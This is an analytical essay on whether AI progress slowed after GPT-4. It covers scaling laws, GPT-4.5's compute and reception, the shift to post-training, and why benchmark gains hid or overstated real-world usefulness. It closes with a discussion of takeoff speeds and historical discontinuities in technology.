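The loss is an average over all the text, including commas, boilerplate and the second halves of long words. The same reduction in loss might therefore come from predicting web-page footers better, which has little practical use, or from getting a few important steps right in a proof.

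On long tasks, the same small gain in accuracy can nearly triple a model's test score or leave it near zero, depending on how accurate the model already was. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each step improves from 98% to 99%, its chance of finishing rises from 13% to 37%. If its accuracy improves from 90% to 91%, it still almost never finishes.

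DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an older model, Gopher, which was four times as large and was trained on about a fifth as much text. By the formulas, the difference in loss between the two is 0.06 (original) or 0.03 (corrected), similar to the predicted drop after GPT-4. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A difference in loss of this size can therefore be noticeable, though the comparison doesn't show how many points a successor to GPT-4 should have gained on harder tests.

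Post-training doesn't appear in the formula. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scores 128.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and o1 scores 142.3. Reasoning training and extra inference compute produced the whole 14-point difference, without a larger pre-trained model.

### GPT-4.5

On 27 February 2025 OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, which let outsiders test the model behind the November reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented it as the company's largest model and a step forward in scaling up pre-training, but gave no figure for training compute.

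Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked Chen whether returns were starting to tail off. "No, we are seeing the same returns," Chen replied, and he placed GPT-4.5 at the "next order of magnitude". This suggests ten times GPT-4's compute, but Chen counted efficiency improvements together with compute when he explained the model's name, so the increase in raw compute may have been smaller. Under a power law, "the same returns" could mean the same percentage improvement, which gets smaller in absolute terms with each order of magnitude.

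Epoch AI estimated from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and other evidence that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, for 90 to 165 days. If each H100 did about three times the work of an older A100, and both ran at a third of their peak speed, the run took between 1 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the increase was between five and 22 times, which is consistent with Chen's figure of an order of magnitude.

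OpenAI published these results next to those of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
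| Freelance coding (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row of the table. It answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, while the other three models in OpenAI's chart scored between 15% and 47%. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of question. But o3-mini did far better in mathematics and on SWE-bench, and cost a small fraction as much to use.

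Epoch's index shows a similar pattern. GPT-4.5 scores 137.2, which is 11.4 points above GPT-4 and about 3 points above the best non-reasoning model of 2024. But it scores 5 points below o1, which OpenAI had released almost three months earlier, so customers who wanted the most capable model already had a better option.

GPT-4.5 met or slightly beat the benchmark scores predicted from its compute, according to the blogger tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. The prediction extended the relationship between compute and benchmark scores in Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. The Llama models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but their training methods were presumably similar because Meta released them within eight months. On this account, GPT-4.5 felt like a letdown because OpenAI had released so many improved models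 since GPT-4 that few people compared GPT-4.5 directly with GPT-4.

This is reasonable evidence against a breakdown in scaling, but it isn't a clean test. A commenter on the post pointed out that post-training had become more effective between generations, and perhaps more focused on these benchmarks. Better post-training could have hidden smaller gains from pre-training. Separating the two effects would require the raw pre-trained models, which OpenAI hasn't released.

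The reaction to GPT-4.5 at launch was muted even among people who liked it. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, wrote that everything was a little better, but not in ways that were easy to point to, according to Dow Jones' *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* (2025). The Decoder noted that Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet outperformed it in many areas. OpenAI's technical paper originally contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", and Fortune reported that the company deleted it within hours.

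On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI told developers that they would lose access to it through the API (the interface that lets other companies' software use a model) on 14 July. A spokesperson said the new GPT-4.1 offered "similar or improved performance" in key areas at a much lower cost, TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model* reported. One developer in the forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* disagreed, having found GPT-4.1 better than GPT-4o but still far behind GPT-4.5. Paying ChatGPT users kept the model for another year. OpenAI then scheduled its retirement for 27 June 2026, as one of several older models with limited usage, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

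### Too few chips, and trouble using them

For most of 2024, hardly anyone could test claim (a) far beyond GPT-4's scale. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times GPT-4's compute. The general claims in the November 2024 reports were therefore based on very few large runs, none of which had yet produced a released model.

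Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why nobody trained a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Counting one H100 as three A100s, a hundred times as much compute in the same time would take about 800,000 H100s. Josh You of Epoch estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs of all kinds at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty times GPT-4's compute, would have used around half of its chips for three months, which Josh You said "would be pretty irresponsible".

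Even the tenfold step was difficult. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI had to split the training across several clusters and change how its software tracked the run.

Some training runs also reportedly failed. In *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, published in the Wall Street Journal, Seetharaman (2024) wrote that the project had been going for more than 18 months and that Microsoft had expected the model around the middle of 2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and had run into new problems each time, according to the article's opening as reproduced by OODA Loop. When Kantrowitz asked about this, Chen said that OpenAI often stops a run, works out what is going on and restarts it, and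 had done the same with GPT-4 and the reasoning models.

Chen's answer doesn't contradict the Journal, since stopping a run may be routine and this one may still have gone badly. But engineering trouble explains GPT-4.5's lateness better than its weakness, because a run that restarts and then finishes properly can still produce the model that the scaling law predicts. The delay did hurt the model's reputation. If it had come out in mid-2024, it would have competed with GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before o1 was released.

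### What a large model costs to run

GPT-4.5 launched at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists the corresponding prices as $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, and $15 and $60 for o1. OpenAI said at launch that it was unsure whether it would keep GPT-4.5 available to developers, because the model was so expensive to serve.

Much of the gap in price probably comes from size. The computing needed for an answer rises in proportion to the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in training compute, split efficiently between model size and training data, makes a model about 3.2 times as large. But OpenAI's customers were no longer using GPT-4. tmychow estimates that the popular models of mid-2024 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4, which would make GPT-4.5 about 13 to 25 times as large as those models. Its prices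 were 15 to 30 times GPT-4o's. The size estimates rely partly on prices, so this match is weaker evidence than it seems, but it gives a rough idea of the problem.

The compute-efficient split makes this worse. As *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but this rule leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects to answer billions of questions does better with a smaller model trained on far more text than the rule suggests. It spends more on training to reach a given loss, but saves on every answer. Because each answer from a very large model costs more, the model has to be much better to be worth selling, and GPT-4.5 was only moderately better.

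### Cheaper gains from post-training

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT had used less than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because extra compute brought the largest gains there.

Until recently, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pre-training would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training would add $4 million. Once researchers had developed the techniques behind reasoning models, around September 2024, tripling the post-training was at least as useful. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a company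 reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. It calls this a rough figure that rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and had both advantages. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data to do this well. Reinforcement learning experiments are also slower and more expensive with a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at coding than OpenAI's, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

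Epoch inferred OpenAI's reasons from outside the company, and its figure for GPT-5 covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company was not using less compute overall. Still, Epoch's account fits the index scores well, since reasoning training and extra inference compute raised OpenAI's scores further above GPT-4o's than a much larger pre-training run did. Epoch assumes that training OpenAI's early reasoning models added 1% to 30% to the compute used for their base models.

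This explanation makes claim (a) partly true in a commercial sense. Larger pre-training runs may have improved models as much as the scaling law predicted and still have become a poor investment, because a better one had become available. The explanation also fits what happened elsewhere. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, according to Epoch, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, yet they improved a great deal.

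The strongest evidence for the more serious version of (a), in which the scaling law itself fails, comes from Google. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported that, according to employees there, the next Gemini was improving more slowly than expected even though Google had trained it with more data and processing power. But the employees gave no figures, and the report doesn't make clear whether they expected what the scaling law predicts or something better. Poor-quality data could also explain the slow improvement, and whether good text was running out is a separate question.

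### Larger runs after GPT-4.5

The advantage of post-training could not last. Epoch cites one estimate that companies were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and tripling it again would be expensive. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer at OpenAI, made a similar argument on X, writing that pre-training "isn't dead" and would become competitive again once the returns on reasoning fell to the same level.

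The shortage of chips eased as well. By December 2025 the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). At that speed, a run with ten times GPT-4's compute would take about two weeks, compared with the three to five and a half months Epoch estimated for GPT-4.5. Josh You nevertheless expected no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

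The larger models of 2025 had mixed results. Transformer says xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat its rivals on benchmarks. Claude Opus 4 may have been more successful. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly four times its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but labels the Opus figure speculative and the Sonnet figure imprecise.

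None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pre-training. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came from different companies with different data and methods, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thought that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result" with money instead of better algorithms. A strong GPT-6 wouldn't isolate that effect either if OpenAI had increased both pre-training and post-training. A fair test needs models of different sizes with the same post-training, released by one company at about the same time. The Llama 3 family of 2024 came much closer to that than any of the later flagships.

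## Why did many people not notice the gains?

By the end of 2024 the best models scored far above GPT-4 on benchmarks, yet many people who used AI every day saw little change. One explanation is that the models really had improved, but in ways that were hard to see in ordinary use. Another is that they had mostly become better at tests. The choice between the two matters for claim (c), that users gain less from each new model. Both could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

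| What to look at | If the gains were real but hard to see | If the gains were mostly on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written questions like the published ones | Similar scores | Clearly lower scores |
| Success on real jobs | Rises | Stays roughly flat |
| Gap between tests and real jobs | Stays about the same in proportion | Keeps widening |
| Experts using the strongest models for hard work | See a large improvement | See little |

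### Easy questions and hard ones

A model that already answers a question well has little room to answer it better. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o1 scores 14 points higher than GPT-4o. For a hypothetical set of hard questions (difficulty 130, slope 0.1), the index's formula predicts a score of 46% for GPT-4o and 77% for o1. For a hypothetical set of easy questions (difficulty 90, same slope), it predicts 97.9% and 99.5%.

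Someone who asks ten of the easy questions a day would go from one bad answer about every five days to one about every 19 days. To notice this fourfold drop in errors, they would have to recognise the bad answers and count them for weeks. Piper (2025), in *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, makes a similar point about progress after OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1. Models had outgrown many established tests, and their improvements now came in specialised areas that casual observers rarely saw.

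### Twenty steps in a row

Long tasks hide progress in another way, as the example of a 100-step task has already suggested. For a job with 20 steps and independent errors, the model's chance of getting every step right is its reliability on one step raised to the 20th power:

| Reliability per step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
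| 99.7% | 94% |

Someone who tries the job with an 80% model and later with a 90% model will conclude both times that AI can't do it, although the second model makes half as many mistakes. Between 90% and 99%, models go from usually failing at the job to usually succeeding. Steady improvement can therefore look like a long standstill followed by a sudden leap, and people who gave up during the standstill have little reason to try again.

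Real jobs are often more forgiving than this, because a model can fix its mistakes. A model that gets 90% of steps right and fixes half of its errors does as well as one that gets 95% right, which triples its chance of finishing. OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to recognise and correct its own mistakes. But some jobs are less forgiving, and even 82% is too low to let a model do them unsupervised.

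### Jumps that depend on the metric

Researchers had already argued about such thresholds in a debate over "emergent abilities". Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the term in 2022 for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They collected many examples in which scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric creates many of these jumps. They argue from the scaling laws that as a model grows, its loss falls smoothly, so its probability of producing each correct token rises smoothly. If a benchmark gives credit only when the whole answer is right, the score for an answer L tokens long is roughly that probability raised to the power L. As in the 20-step calculation, the score stays near zero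 and then rises sharply. A metric that gives partial credit, such as the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer, improves gradually instead.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. When models from the GPT-3 family did addition and multiplication, the jumps disappeared if the score counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. Under the all-or-nothing metric, a test with many more questions showed that the smaller models scored above chance, but by too little for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. The paper also produced similar jumps in image models by using suitably harsh metrics.

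Wei answered that the harsh metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for a sum needs every digit to be right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) raised a different objection. On some benchmarks, its models did no better than chance until pre-training loss fell below a certain level, even on metrics that gave partial credit. The choice of metric therefore explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

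Wei's and Schaeffer's points are compatible, because a model's underlying skill can grow smoothly even if the model becomes useful for a particular job suddenly. Schaeffer's argument also applies to plateaus. A flat score on an all-or-nothing test is weak evidence that a model has stopped improving, because the model may have improved but not yet enough to get whole answers right.

### The chatbot most people used

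Many people never tried the models responsible for the gains of late 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview in September only to paying ChatGPT customers, and at first limited them to 30 messages a week. Free users had GPT-4o and its smaller version. GPT-4o had barely improved on GPT-4, so their impression of a slowdown was accurate for the models they had.

For most of the year after o1-preview was released, ordinary users could learn little about the most capable models from their own experience, because few of them used reasoning models. In August 2025 Altman wrote on X that, before GPT-5 came out, 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users had used a reasoning model on a given day. GPT-5 chose automatically whether to reason at length, and the shares quickly rose to 24% and 7%.

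### Lovely's case for invisible progress

Lovely (2025) combined several of these points in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, published in TIME on 8 January. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December with record scores on some of the hardest technical benchmarks. Lovely wrote that many mainstream news sites didn't mention it in the following weeks, and that headlines in the Wall Street Journal, WIRED and the New York Times around that time suggested AI was slowing down. He concluded that progress had become "invisible to most people".

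Lovely's evidence came mainly from science and programming. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest set of questions in a test of PhD-level science. By September 2024 o1 had passed the human experts' score, and o3 then improved on o1. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real problems in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Lovely credited much of the progress in programming to scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and take many actions in a row. Few people do graduate-level science or write software for a living, so most would not see these gains themselves. They would still see chatbots make obvious mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

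Lovely disputed the view that little had happened since GPT-4. But he acknowledged that the hidden gains might add up to less than the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that a jump that large might never come again.

His evidence explains why readers might have missed the improvement. But most of it consists of test scores, so it is much weaker against the objection that models had only become better at tests. The article also says there is some evidence that AI is already speeding up scientific research. However, TIME later removed a reference to a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers that had reported large gains from AI in a materials laboratory, after MIT disowned the paper.

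His best evidence was an experiment METR published in November 2024. METR wrote new and unconventional machine-learning tasks, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers in training. AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) did better than human experts when both had the equivalent of two hours. With longer limits the median expert won, though at eight hours the best agents still beat well over a third of the experts. But METR's tasks had automatic scoring, which much real work lacks.

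### Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor's answer

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *Is AI progress slowing down?* two days before OpenAI announced o3. They thought it was too early to conclude that the move to larger models was over, because outsiders didn't know which new ideas and data sources AI companies had tried. They also advised readers to stop deferring to industry leaders, who they thought knew little more about the future than other experts and had a commercial interest in their predictions.

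Reasoning models and other ways of using more inference compute were expected to bring rapid but uneven gains. Extra computation helps in mathematics and programming for two reasons. Working through intermediate steps improves accuracy, much as pen and paper help a person, and checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Extra computation doesn't help much when the model lacks the knowledge it needs. For example, a model that doesn't know a language's idioms can't work them out by thinking for longer.

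o1's results fitted this pattern. It did much better than models like GPT-4o in mathematics, physics and the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Its gains were smaller in biology and econometrics, and negligible in English. A person who used a chatbot mainly for writing would have noticed almost no improvement, because o1 was barely better at that kind of work.

They also ran an experiment in which a model keeps generating solutions until a separate checker accepts one. If the checker makes even occasional mistakes, performance on many realistic coding tasks peaks at around ten attempts and then declines. The model solves the problems it can solve within the first few tries, so a growing share of the later acceptances are wrong answers that the checker missed, and a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. This matters outside the benchmark because few workplaces have a perfect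 checker.

The essay's broadest claim was that better models have very little immediate effect on how useful AI is. It attributed this to the gap between capability and reliability (for example, a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time is a bad app) and to the slow work of building products. It noted that the main technology of the web was in place by the mid-1990s, but web applications took another decade or two to realise its potential. Companies might need just as long to make full use of the AI models that already existed.

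Narayanan and colleagues accepted that o1 was more capable in some domains and saw signs that it was more reliable too, so they were not saying that the gains were only on tests. If they were right about products, users would notice little for years even if every benchmark gain were real. Their list of weaknesses partly went out of date. On a benchmark for reproducing the results of research papers, the best agent using o1-mini scored 24%, compared with 38% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a weakness they thought would be fairly easy to fix. By 2026 OpenAI's researchers were giving agents jobs that take a person several hours.

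### Leaked questions and faulty tests

Test scores can also rise without any improvement in skill. Benchmark questions often end up on the web, sometimes with the answers, and from there in the training text, a problem researchers call contamination. A model trained on a question may repeat the answer without being able to solve a similar problem.

Researchers can test for contamination directly by writing new questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote more than a thousand school mathematics problems to match those in GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, a sign that they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did about as well on both sets. Contamination therefore doesn't explain the leading models' scores on this test, although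 the problems were easy by the standards of late 2024.

SWE-bench Verified had more serious flaws. It consists of 500 real software problems, and a program checks each proposed fix by running tests. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI released an audit and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

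Memorised answers raise scores, while faulty tests lower them. OpenAI's sample contained about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model could lose up to 16 points for correct work. That can make comparisons between top models unreliable, but it barely affects the rise from 4.4% to 72% that Lovely cited. Contamination could account for part of that rise, but the public projects behind the benchmark were on the web before 2024, so the earlier models may also have seen some of the answers.

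### Work that no program can check

A model can be good at well-defined problems it hasn't memorised and still struggle with office work. According to Lee, benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and the goal may change along the way. People may also disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

METR tried some tasks of this kind in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues updated its measurements. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than humans at rating philosophical arguments. On tasks with checkable answers, some capabilities kept improving exponentially.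 Narayanan and colleagues had predicted this uneven pattern, and Kapoor said the results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. But low scores in 2026 don't show whether models have improved at judgement since 2024. Finding out would require giving the older models the same tasks.

Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reported a similar gap in programming shortly before the launch of Gemini 4 in 2026. People with direct access to the model said it did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it for their work. Google denied that the model was underperforming in areas such as coding, and another employee said it did not have trouble with messy real-world code. Like the reports about Orion, this one relied on unnamed sources and gave no figures for the disputed performance.

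### Real tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has since published figures on how well its agents do in everyday research, and explained the method in *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September. An AI classifier looks at the tasks researchers gave to coding agents, estimates how long each would take a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. The figures exclude cases with an unclear outcome. Of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

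OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update in November gave success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These were jobs that OpenAI's staff wanted done, with no published answers to memorise, and success rates roughly doubled or better in seven months. If the gains existed only on tests, these rates should have stayed about flat. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may be due to researchers changing which tasks they delegated. That change could also have hidden some of the improvement, since people tend to delegate harder work as their tools improve, and the September post found researchers delegating more high-level tasks over time.

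Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those for launching one, and 25% of those for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. It says that agents remain weak at research judgement and planning experiments, and that their work can look finished but contain serious mistakes.

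OpenAI's researchers, who use the strongest models for hard work, do seem to have noticed an improvement. In an internal poll, 27 out of 28 said they would rather have the company's latest internal model than a mid-career human engineer together with a model from 2024. The sample was small, however, and the respondents work for the company that makes the model.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

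AI's performance on real work improved, but *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argued in November 2026 that it had fallen far behind the benchmarks. Naam used data from OpenAI and a similar chart from Google to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for vague requests and faulty tools.

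He compared these figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's data, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the index, so a model's index score can be used to estimate its horizon even if METR hasn't tested it. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times his figure.

Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are often new to the code, and an expert on that code might be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges this and points out that his gaps are much larger than tenfold, but dividing them by ten would leave gaps of three to four times. Another part comes from extrapolation, since the longest 80% horizon METR had measured on the chart he shows was about four hours.

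An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to length. If 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to carry out, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, but it is hard to know how large it should be.

He further argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the two rates for each month at the midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these horizons:

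| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the three to four months METR estimates for its own tasks in recent years, but faster than METR's long-run average of about six and a half. At 80%, it hardly grew. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. But success rates fell more gradually with task length in October than in March. Agents had improved most on the long tasks and were still failing at a fair number of short ones.

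On these numbers, how far real work fell behind the benchmarks depends on how reliable an agent has to be. People who can check the result and try again get much of the benefit when an agent succeeds half the time, but people who have to trust the result without checking have gained much less. Marcus made this objection to METR's headline chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026). He wrote that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliable performance, and that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape but much shorter horizons.

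Naam's opponents can cite METR's late-2026 study of Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that the company's AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as confirmation of what the companies had been saying. If AI agents speed up the building of better AI, they must be doing useful work. But METR measured progress with a capability index built from test scores, and Anthropic redacted some of the key findings. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although agents had automated parts of it.

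### More code, but few more releases

Outside the AI companies, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared how much code people wrote with how much software they released. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, so critics can reasonably ask how useful the extra code was.

The gap between code and releases doesn't require the code to be worthless. Making software also involves deciding what to build, testing it, reviewing it and fixing what users complain about. Suppose coding takes up a share s of the work, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of:

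1 / (1 − s + s / 2.8)

If programmers spend about 36% of their time writing code, a 180% rise in coding and a 30% rise in releases are what one would expect from a tool that works. The match is only rough, because 180% was the largest effect in the study and writing more code isn't the same as writing it faster.

The downloads are harder to explain this way. People have limited time to try new programs, and a new one often replaces another that did the same job, so downloads may not rise even if the new releases are as useful as the old ones. The flat downloads suggest that users had so far gained little from the extra software, even if the programmers who wrote it had gained a lot.

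## Are large advances built from small ones?

Some people who rejected the reports of a slowdown said that the small improvements of 2024 mattered because large breakthroughs grow out of small ones. This could be a historical claim that breakthroughs usually follow weaker versions of themselves, or a prediction that continued small advances will eventually produce one. The historical claim has decent support, but there is much less for the prediction, which is what matters for judging whether progress is about to stall.

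### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made a well-known argument for the historical claim in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which discusses whether very powerful AI would arrive suddenly or gradually. He reasons that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of something very useful is also useful, so it should have effects before the better version arrives.

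Paul Christiano turned this idea into a forecast about the world economy, which now doubles in about 25 years. If AI ever makes the economy double in a single year, he expects it to have already doubled over a four-year period that ended before that year began. He meant this as a tendency with exceptions, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a sudden change about a one-in-three chance.

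The argument works only where people are already trying hard to improve something. Christiano therefore doesn't count it as a counterexample that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no technology. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so a fairly simple change could bring an enormous gain in those abilities. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should find the easy gains one at a time.

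Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that powerful AI could arrive suddenly, replied that progress may look gradual only after someone has found the right quantity to plot. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. This is a threshold effect like the ones that hid progress from chatbot users. Yudkowsky also thinks that some inventions have no useful weaker version. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was the first that could fly, and the atomic bomb had no slightly worse predecessor.

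Christiano cited chess programs, ships and computers, while Yudkowsky cited Bitcoin and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. There are so many inventions to choose from that anyone can make either case by picking examples.

### Counting jumps in the history of technology

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, tried to count sudden jumps in progress. The researchers looked for inventions that seemed sudden, chose something measurable about each one, such as the pounds of cotton a person could gin in a day, and collected historical figures. They then compared each new figure with the one expected from the earlier trend.

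In their worked example, a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention now raises it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the invention came 95 years early. The researchers recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". They also called a jump "robust" if they judged the old trend clear enough.

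These are some of their results:

| Development | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 years |
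| Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton ginned per person per day | 10 to 25 years |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Playing strength | None over 10 years |

Of the 38 trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), 15 had at least one large jump, and 12 had one that was also robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. According to the paper, each event clearly advanced some measure by more than another century at the old rate would have.

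Large jumps do happen, but AI Impacts picked these trends because they seemed likely to contain one, and treats its counts as something like an upper limit for technology in general. Even in this sample, large, robust jumps accounted for only 14% of the progress in an average trend. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job. This fits Christiano's argument, since people work hardest on the main job, but six trends is a very small sample.

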